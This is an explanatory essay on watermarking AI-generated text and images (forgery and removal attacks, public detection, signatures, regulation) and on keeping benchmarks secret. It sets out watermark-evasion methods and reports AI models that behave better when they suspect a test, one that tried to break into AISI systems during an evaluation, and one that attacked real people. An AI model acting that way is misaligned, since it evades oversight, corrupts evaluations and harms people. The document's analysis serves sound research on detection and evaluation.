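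This shows that the random walk was a poor practical attack with the tools of the time, but it is weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. A text can keep the plot of its original and still lose every trace of the key, so an attacker doesn't need the walk's output to be completely independent of the starting text. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna also suggest that a strong model rewriting the whole text at once does better than a long series of small edits. The theorem still holds, and its assumptions become more realistic as models get better at judging and rewriting text.

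### Marks in an image's starting noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to make an image. A provider can hide a watermark in the starting noise. *Gaussian Shading*, for example, encrypts a message with a secret key and uses the encrypted bits to set the signs of the noise values, while their sizes stay random. The signs look random to anyone without the key. To check an image, the provider approximately reverses the process to estimate the starting noise, then decrypts the signs and compares the message with those on file. The message can identify the user who requested the image.

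Running the process backwards introduces errors that can flip some signs. A *pseudorandom error-correcting code* adds redundancy so that the key holder can still recover the message. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) explains that the coded bits still look random to every efficient observer without the key, which makes the watermark undetectable.

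Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from copying the mark. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who takes one marked image and uses an unrelated public model to estimate its starting noise. The attacker then generates a new picture from that noise, or adjusts an existing photo until it appears to come from the same noise. The attacker can't read the encrypted message but can still copy it to another picture, because nothing ties the message to the picture's content.

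The photo attack forged Gaussian Shading marks at least 95% of the time on all four models tested, and the detector attributed the forgeries to the user who had made the original. The attack also forged marks from *Tree-Ring*, which hides a circular pattern in the noise, 84% to 100% of the time on three models but only 23% of the time on the fourth, FLUX.1. A similar procedure removes marks by pushing the image away from its original noise. *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (2025) found that one marked image was also enough to attack two other methods, RingID and WIND.

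Using several keys helps against a different attack, which averages many marked images to extract the pattern. In a small study by Aremu and colleagues, using four keys cut that attack's success on Tree-Ring from 100% to 2%. Several keys would probably not stop an attack that copies the mark from a single image, because each image carries the mark of only one key.

*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that an attacker who uses a different model from the provider's can't recover the starting noise perfectly, even with unlimited computing power. This alone doesn't prevent forgery, because a detector has to tolerate errors in genuine images too. But the errors in forgeries follow a pattern, which Lee and colleagues use to reject many forgeries before checking the watermark. The pattern comes from the mismatch between the two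 models, so the method would probably miss forgeries made with the provider's own model. It therefore depends on keeping the model's weights secret as well as the key, so providers that publish their weights can't rely on it.

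## Watermarks that anyone can check

To check a text for a secret-key watermark, an outsider has to ask the provider or someone the provider trusts with the key. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this can be a problem. The text may be private, such as a summary of someone's medical records. The provider may also have a stake in the answer. If a company is accused of generating a harmful text, a court would have to take the company's word on whether the text carries its watermark.

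Publishing the key would solve both problems but ruin the watermark. Anyone with the key can compute the score of every possible word, so they could pick words that remove the watermark or forge it.

### Digital signatures

Cryptographers solved a similar problem for messages in the 1970s. In a *digital signature* scheme, the signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. The scheme is unforgeable if no efficient attacker can sign a new message, even after collecting signatures on any number of other messages.

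In a small example of an RSA signature, Alice publishes the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. To sign a message whose hash is 2, she computes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33. Bob cubes 29, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the hash. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the secret exponent, so real keys use far larger numbers.

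The signing key is still a secret that can leak, but the person checking doesn't need it. For a watermark, the hard part is embedding the signature in the text.

### Hiding a signature in the words

Fairoze and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. The model writes a short opening block as usual, 16 or 32 characters long in their experiments.
2. The provider hashes this block and signs the hash, which gives a signature of 328 bits.
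3. The provider combines the signature with a second hash of the block by exclusive or, so that its bits look random.
4. The model proposes the next block of text. If the block hashes to the next bit of the signature, the provider keeps it. Otherwise the model tries again, and this continues until the text carries every bit.

The last step is called *rejection sampling*. About half of all blocks hash to the right bit, so each bit takes two tries on average. With 16 characters per bit, the signature fills 5,248 characters, or about 1,000 tokens. Doubling the block length doubles the space the signature needs.

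Sometimes the model has no real choice of words. After "Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "rex", even if it hashes to the wrong value. The provider can therefore add redundant bits, 360 in total, so that the checker can correct up to two wrong blocks.

Anyone with the public key can check a text by hashing the blocks, recovering the signature and testing it against the opening block. They need neither the model nor any secret. Readers without the public key can't efficiently tell the marked text from ordinary output, provided the model has enough choice of words.

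The scheme is provably unforgeable: an attacker who has the public key and many genuine texts must break the signature scheme to produce a text that passes the check but shares no block-length stretch with the genuine ones. Any such text must contain a valid signature on a new opening block.

This guarantee is limited because the signature covers only the opening block. A forger can copy those 16 or 32 characters from a genuine text, read off the signature that follows, and use the public hash function to write a different continuation that carries the same bits. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since the forgery shares one block with a genuine text. Signing a longer opening would force the forger to copy more, but the forger could still change the rest of the text.

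The scheme also loses most of its resistance to editing. The hash of each block covers the blocks before it, so one changed character changes about half of the bits that follow. If someone changes a random 1% of the tokens, a 1,000-token signature stays intact with probability 0.99^1000, about 1 in 23,000. A secret-key detector with a four-token context would lose only about 5% of its evidence from the same edits. Fairoze and colleagues mention a 2024 scheme by other researchers that is public and tolerates edits, but it isn't yet practical.

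Signatures designed to resist quantum computers would make the length problem worse. The experiments used short elliptic-curve signatures, which quantum computers could break. The shortest signatures under the post-quantum standard ML-DSA are 2,420 bytes, 59 times as long, and would need about 59,000 tokens.

### Why robust and public are hard to combine

Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, looked for a way around this trade-off in images. A fragile public watermark is easy to make. The provider signs everything in the image except the last bit of each color value, then stores the signature in those bits. No value changes by more than one level, so the image looks the same. However, saving it in a compressed format can destroy the signature.

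For the check to still work after such changes, the provider has to sign something that stays nearly the same when the image changes a little. The paper uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image so that similar images get similar lists. The provider signs the embedding and hides it, along with the signature, in the image with an ordinary robust watermark. A checker extracts the two, verifies the signature, and tests whether the signed embedding is close to the embedding of the image being checked.

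The researchers proved that this scheme works if its parts do, but the network is the weak part. Because the check is public, attackers have the network's weights and can build adversarial examples against it. They can copy the signed embedding and signature from a genuine picture into a fake one, then adjust the fake slightly until its embedding matches the signed one.

One of the best networks tested, SSCD, rated a matching pair of images as more similar than a non-matching pair 98.6% of the time. An attack that changed each color value by at most 4 levels out of 255 cut this to 5.7%. Another network, DINOv2, resisted somewhat better, but Fairoze and colleagues found that an attacker could efficiently break every network they tried. Apple had a similar problem in 2021 with NeuralHash, a network that ran on users' devices to recognize known images of child abuse. Researchers soon found ways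 to make unrelated images match.

Space is a smaller obstacle. A standard signature takes 384 to 512 bits, while the public image watermark in question holds about 200. The image could instead carry a reference to an online database, but the check would then fail whenever the database is down.

A detector must accept altered copies of a picture to be robust and reject different pictures to be unforgeable. Doing both requires a network that distinguishes altered copies from different pictures roughly as people do, even for images designed to fool it, and nobody knows how to build one. Signing exact bits avoids the problem only by treating every altered copy as a different picture.

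### What a public detector gives away

The alternative is to keep an ordinary statistical watermark and accept some risk. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues measured that risk. They watermarked answers to 1,000 questions, with an average answer length of 360 tokens, and set the detector to flag one unmarked text in 1,000. Attackers tried to remove the mark from these answers or add it to answers written by people.

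The table gives their success rates against Gumbel-max, the method that picks the token with the highest adjusted score, with a single key:

| Attack | No detector | Yes/no answers | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

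Publishing a score for each token shows an attacker exactly which words to change. To remove the watermark, the attacker finds the word with the highest score, uses a language model to generate plausible substitutes, and picks the one with the lowest score. To forge the watermark, the attacker replaces low-scoring words with high-scoring ones. Publishing only a total score for each text is hardly safer, because an attacker can submit the text with and without a word and compare the totals.

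An attacker who wants to remove the mark can use a detector's yes/no answer mainly to learn when to stop. They can try increasingly free paraphrases and keep the first one the detector doesn't flag, which changes the text slightly less than paraphrasing without checking.

Yes/no answers barely helped attackers forge watermarks, but the attackers in these tests made at most a few dozen queries per text. A detector that flags one unmarked text in 1,000 will flag about one in 1,000 fresh rewrites by chance, so a forger who can submit several thousand varied rewrites will probably find one that passes. A public yes/no detector therefore needs query limits, just as login codes need limits on guesses.

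Such a detector also has to run on the provider's server to keep the key secret, so someone who wants to check a private medical summary has to upload it.

### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose using two keys and publishing one. For each token, a random choice decides which key supplies the scores. Anyone can test a text against the public key, while the provider tests it against both. The public test is weaker because it uses only half of the signal. It missed 9% of untouched watermarked texts, compared with 1.7% for the combined test.

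The provider can detect many attacks that use the public key. In untampered text, each token is equally likely to score higher under the public key or the private key. An attacker who picks words by their public score changes these odds. Without tampering, the chance that ten tokens in a row score higher under the public key is 1 in 1,024.

The actual test also accounts for the size of each difference. It adds up the differences, then randomly flips their signs 50,000 times to estimate how often chance alone produces a total at least as extreme. A text that fails the combined watermark test is checked for removal, and one that passes is checked for forgery. Unmarked text can trigger a false alarm at either stage, which doubles its error rate to about 2 in 1,000.

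The next table shows how often removal succeeded when the attacker had the public token scores:

| Removal attack | Fools the public test | Fools the combined test | Also escapes the tampering test | Success of the same attack without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing 10% of words | 100% | 79% | 32% | 7% |
| Changing 20% of words | 100% | 99% | 3% | 27% |
| Rephrasing | 100% | 100% | 63% | 82% |

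Using the public key heavily hurts the attacker, because it leaves an obvious imbalance. The public detector still helps the attacker a great deal when 10% of the words are changed, but at 20% the attacker would do better to ignore it.

An adaptive attacker can push the public score far enough to fool the combined test but not so far that the imbalance shows. The best forgeries changed individual words and escaped both tests 45% of the time. With a detector, removal by rephrasing succeeded 99% of the time, compared with just over 80% without one, and reduced quality by nearly the same amount. When the public detector gave only yes/no answers, adaptive removal worked about as well as removal without a detector.

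Milis and colleagues conclude that a public detector poses a real but bounded risk. That seems fair for a yes/no service with query limits, but it understates the risk of publishing the key. Anyone could then compute token scores themselves, and forgers would succeed almost half the time.

The defence also depends entirely on keeping the private key secret. If it leaks, an attacker can change both scores equally and leave no imbalance. Only the provider can run the tampering test, so it could dismiss an embarrassing genuine text as a forgery, and nobody outside could check.

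### Proving what the secret detector found

A *zero-knowledge proof* can address that kind of distrust. It lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else, such as the secret that makes it true. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses one to show that a provider ran its watermark detector correctly.

The provider first publishes a commitment to its key. In a dispute, it runs the detector on the text, announces how many tokens are on the green lists (the words the key favours), and proves that this count follows from the text and the committed key. The verifier can then compute the watermark score from the count. The commitment prevents the provider from using a different key in the detector to deny that it generated a harmful text.

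Such proofs take a lot of computation for ordinary detectors, so Duan and colleagues changed the watermark slightly. Their version hashes each word with the key and counts it as green if the result is below a fixed threshold, instead of sorting the vocabulary at random to choose the green words. They also used hash functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs. In their tests, setting up and producing a proof for a text of 2,000 tokens took about 30 seconds with a green-list watermark and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text. Checking a proof took at most two seconds.

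The result is publicly verifiable but not publicly detectable, because the provider still has to see the text and agree to run the detector. The proof also doesn't show how the model wrote its text, so a dishonest provider could commit to a key it never uses and then truthfully prove that none of its output carries that key's mark. Outsiders could catch this by generating a few texts with the model and asking for proofs on those.

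Each PVMark proof also reveals the exact number of green tokens, not just whether the text is watermarked. Anyone who can get proofs for many slightly different texts therefore learns a score for each one, which makes the watermark easy to forge or remove. A proof showing only whether the count is above or below the threshold would reveal less.

### Separate networks and public registries

Other designs try to let people detect the watermark without being able to embed it. One trains separate neural networks for embedding and detection and publishes only the detector. Duan and colleagues warn that if the mark depends on only a few preceding tokens, an attacker can use the public detector to train a network that reverses it. Fairoze and colleagues write that watermarks of this type have no formal guarantees.

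*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts the signature in a public registry instead of in the text. The provider signs a record containing a 32-bit code, and the text carries only statistical evidence for that code. The scheme expands the code into 96 check bits, each the exclusive or of three of the code's bits. It assigns every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1 for one of the check bits, and the generator prefers tokens whose values are correct. To check a text, a verifier takes the majority value for each check bit and looks for a signed record that agrees with the results.

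No single token has much effect on detection, so the mark survives editing far better than a hidden signature does. In tests on 30 texts of 2,000 tokens, the detector recognized at least 29 after each of eight kinds of change, including randomly deleting or replacing 10% of the tokens. For texts of 500 tokens, random deletion cut the detection rate to 80%.

The evidence against false positives is much weaker. According to the paper, the detector accepts a text if at least half of the check bits agree with a record. Ordinary text should agree on about half by chance, so about half of ordinary texts should pass. Yet the detector rejected all 30, which would happen about once in a billion times under this rule. The program therefore probably didn't follow it.

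The paper's proof requires a threshold above 50%. With 90 usable check bits and a threshold of 70%, it limits the chance of a false positive to about 1 in 1,300 for each record in the registry. For several thousand records, the combined limit exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

The prototype also does not prevent forgery under an existing record. Its design calls for votes that only the provider can compute but anyone can check, and Fu and colleagues used a placeholder for that step. If anyone can compute the votes, anyone can write text that supports a code the provider has already signed, so the registry only stops forgers from inventing new codes.

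### Signed labels on files

Image files can carry a signature outside the picture itself. The C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The record contains a hash of the content, which no longer matches if even one bit of the picture changes. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the signing key can make a valid record for a different picture.

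But the label is very easy to lose. Anthropic, which attaches these labels to files that Claude generates, says they can be lost when a file is converted to another format, re-saved or captured in a screenshot. A missing label is therefore almost no evidence of where a picture came from.

A watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot, but its detector usually depends on a secret. Fairoze and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that all known commercial watermarks let only trusted users add or detect the mark. In November 2025 Google began letting people check images for its SynthID watermark through the Gemini app. The key stays on Google's servers, however, so users have to trust the answer.

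| | C2PA label | Image watermark with a secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | Anyone with the public key | Whoever the provider allows |
| Forgery | Requires the signing key or a broken signature scheme | Possible for some methods with one marked image |
| Screenshot | Removes the label | Often leaves the mark readable |

Watermarks and provenance records can work together. According to Fairoze and colleagues, the C2PA group was considering using a watermark in a picture to recover its lost record. An attacker could copy that watermark to another picture, but a viewer who retrieves the record could notice that it describes a different image, if the record includes enough detail.

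Anthropic's own tools follow the same division. Its checker for C2PA labels is free and open to everyone, unlike its detector for text watermarks.

### What the law requires of detectors

The European Commission published the final version of its voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026, setting out practical steps for meeting the EU AI Act's marking duties (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

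*Transparency of AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that signatories of the Code must offer detection to people with a relevant interest, such as users, researchers and businesses that deploy the system. Detection must usually be free, though smaller providers may charge if it is costly to run. The Code does not require tools that try to recognize AI content after someone has stripped its marks, on the grounds that such tools are too immature.

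The law firm PLMJ notes that the Code deals separately with access to less reliable methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, says the limited access to its text detector is consistent with its commitments. It plans to widen access over time.

The Code also allows providers to export detection results with a digital signature, a hash of the content and a timestamp, according to PLMJ. A journalist could then show an editor that a result came from the provider. The signature doesn't show that the detector was right or that the provider ran it honestly. Showing that it was run honestly would take a proof like PVMark's.

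California's SB 942, enacted in September 2024, requires wider access but covers fewer kinds of content. A company whose generative AI system has more than a million monthly users must offer the public a free tool for checking whether an image, video or audio file came from that system. The law doesn't require a tool for text. A later law delayed SB 942's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Companies may place reasonable limits on access to address demonstrable security risks, which should allow them to stop a forger from submitting thousands of versions of the same file.

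## Secret test questions for AI models

Outsiders learn a little about a watermark key from every answer a public detector gives. The questions that researchers use to test AI models also become less secret with use, because nobody can ask a question without showing it to someone.

Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions with known answers. A score on 1,000 algebra problems is mainly useful for estimating how the model would do on all problems of that kind. The distribution can be public. For example, everyone may know that the test covers school algebra with whole-number answers. The sampled value is the particular set of questions, and the estimate is reliable only if those questions had no influence on the model.

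In that case, if the 1,000 questions are independent draws, the probability that the score is off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.4%, by Hoeffding's inequality.

### What a leak does to a score

*Contamination* means that test questions or their answers have got into a model's training data. Suppose a model solves 60% of fresh questions, but a fifth of the test has leaked and it answers all of those correctly. Its score is

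0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%.

The model now appears to beat an honest competitor that solves 65%. The same leak would raise a score from 20% to 36%, but from 95% only to 96%, so weak models gain most. A longer test doesn't help if a fifth of its questions have also leaked.

A score of 68% can come from skill or from leaked questions, so detecting the leak requires new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a new version of GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. The writers used no AI and produced 2,108 problems, of which 1,205 remained after checks for errors and for similarity to the original.

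The two sets of problems seem about equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two older models that couldn't have trained on GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

Some other models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed hardly any drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had also learned some arithmetic.

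The drop doesn't directly measure how many questions leaked. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have picked the version of their model that scored best on the benchmark, without training on its questions.

This can matter a lot on short tests. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each version would solve 60% of fresh questions, and their mistakes are independent. On a test of 100 questions, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average, which is more than the leak produced in the first example. On a test of 1,000 questions, it will score about 63%.

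### How secrecy gets used up

To test a proprietary model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's own servers, which may log them. Zhang and colleagues did this because they believed that providers typically don't train on such data, but they held back a few extra problems as a precaution. If a later model does much better on the test than on the held-back problems, the test has probably leaked. The logs don't contain the official answers, but a company could pay someone to work them out.

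Some benchmarks let developers submit answers and return only the total score. If the benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a developer can learn every correct answer within 1,001 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total rises or falls. Evaluators can make this harder by rounding the scores and limiting submissions.

Sharing the grading program removes those limits, because developers can then test as many answers as they like in private. If the program contains the correct answers, sharing it leaks the whole test. *FrontierMath* is a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Its open-problems part has no stored answers to leak, because the problems are unsolved and the grader only checks whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI sells access to these graders to everyone on the same terms, partly to pay for new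 problems, since each problem must be replaced once it is solved.

The model being tested may itself look for the answers. A setup error had made one test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the systems of AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. No information leaked.

Benchmark authors often put a *canary string* in their files, a long random string that appears nowhere else. Unlike the canaries that protect return addresses, it is public. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete every document that contains it. This works only if they choose to do it, and it misses copies without the string, such as a question someone posts on a forum. Many developers also delete documents that share long runs of words with a known benchmark, but that misses paraphrases and translations.

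A canary string can also provide evidence of contamination. If the string has 128 random bits, a model that completes it correctly has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, though that document may be an article about canary strings rather than the test. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the questions.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced the main FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very hard problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was still preparing as a holdout set. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this, and Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement.

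OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Outsiders had to rely on that promise for problems whose solutions OpenAI held. Epoch AI could use the holdout set to test whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

Epoch AI published such comparisons for two OpenAI models in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

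| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, and neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. But the comparison could easily miss a modest leak. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 problems and lacked them for 53. With groups of that size, chance can produce a difference of about 15 points in either direction, so an advantage of 8 points would usually go undetected.

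In Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which a leak can't explain. The groups contained only 28 and 20 problems, and the unseen ones may have been easier. If so, this difference could also mask any advantage the models gained from a leak.

The answer to a secret question can also be public already. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

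Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because fewer people can check the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. Errors on that scale could distort a score more than a small leak would.

### Three ways to keep a test fresh

Evaluators can reuse a fixed set of hidden questions, generate new ones for each model, or publish a hash of the questions first and the questions later.

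| Design | What must stay hidden | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hidden questions | The questions and answers, as long as the test is in use | Very little | Each use may expose the questions |
| Questions generated after the developer freezes the model | The generator's seed, until the freeze | The questions and the grading | The test covers only what the generator can produce |
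| Questions with a published hash | The questions, until the last model has answered | That the evaluator didn't change the questions | Someone may have seen the questions early |

A generator can be a template with blanks for numbers, such as "A baker fills a boxes with b rolls each and sells c rolls. How many are left?" If a, b and c each range from 10 to 99, there are 729,000 versions. The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, and a public randomness beacon then supplies the seed for choosing the numbers, so the questions work like challenges issued after a commitment. The evaluator must also make sure the answers come from the model whose weights were hashed.

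This gives a public-distribution guarantee. Hoeffding's bound holds even if the developer has studied the generator and every earlier test, because nobody could know the new questions when the model was frozen. But the bound applies only to questions from that generator. A developer can train a model on millions of baker problems until it solves them all, and the model may still fail a problem about train times. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that generated tests vary the numbers but cover only a tiny part of the possible problems.

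Changing more than the numbers in a question gives a broader test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four. Each group has one newly written question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026). The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants.

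This drop isn't evidence that the questions leaked. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are independent, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, so much of the drop could occur even if rewording made no difference. To look for memorized answers, an evaluator should compare accuracy on an old question with accuracy on its new variants, using one try for each. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private, so they could also compare accuracy on the two parts over time.

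Where no generator exists, an evaluator can write the questions by hand and publish a hash of each one before testing any model. As with Alice's call in the coin toss, the evaluator needs to hash each question together with its own long random string. After the test, the evaluator reveals the questions and strings, and anyone can check that the evaluator didn't drop questions that a favored model got wrong. Hashing each question separately also lets the evaluator reveal 200 questions a year from a set of 1,000 and keep using the others.

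The hash doesn't show that the questions were secret before the test, since an evaluator could publish it and sell the questions to a developer the same day. It also doesn't show that the questions were good, though people can look for errors after the reveal. Zhang and colleagues promised to release their problems by June 2025, or sooner if several open models reached 95%. Publishing a hash with such a promise would let readers check that the released problems were the ones in the test.

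Generated questions seem best for skills such as arithmetic, where a program can produce varied problems and check the answers. For research mathematics, people still have to write most of the questions, and hashing and retiring them after use is probably worth the effort when a lot depends on the score.

### When the model recognizes a test

A model may recognize a secret question as a test even if it has never seen the question before. Tests often involve invented companies, tidy instructions and a tempting shortcut. A model that notices these signs may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

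The indistinguishability game used for encryption shows when test results would carry over to real use. A judge receives either a test situation or a real one and guesses which it is. If no judge who can run the model and recognize misbehavior has an advantage above ε, then the model's rate of misbehavior in real use is at most ε higher than in the test. If the difference were larger, a judge could get an advantage above ε by guessing "real" whenever the model misbehaved. For example, if the model misbehaves in 1% of tests and ε = 0.02, it misbehaves in at most 3% of real situations. If a judge can nearly always tell the two apart, there is no useful limit.

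AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model might do this just as often with real users, so the figure doesn't mean it can tell tests from real use 96% of the time, and considering the question may not change what it does. But good behavior in such a test is mostly evidence of how the model acts when it suspects a test. If a model misbehaved 10% of the time when it didn't suspect a test and never when it did, a test that made it suspicious in 96% of runs would show misbehavior in only 0.4% of runs.

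Evaluators therefore need to measure how much the suspicion changes behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

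In its own audits, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and an AI judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection, because readers can't correct the test results without that information.

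Models can also mistake real people for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that attacked real people during a test. In later simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. Monitoring covers real use, so it doesn't depend on making a test look real, but it is slow to find rare problems. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a monitor has to watch about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it, and by then the model has already done it in real use.
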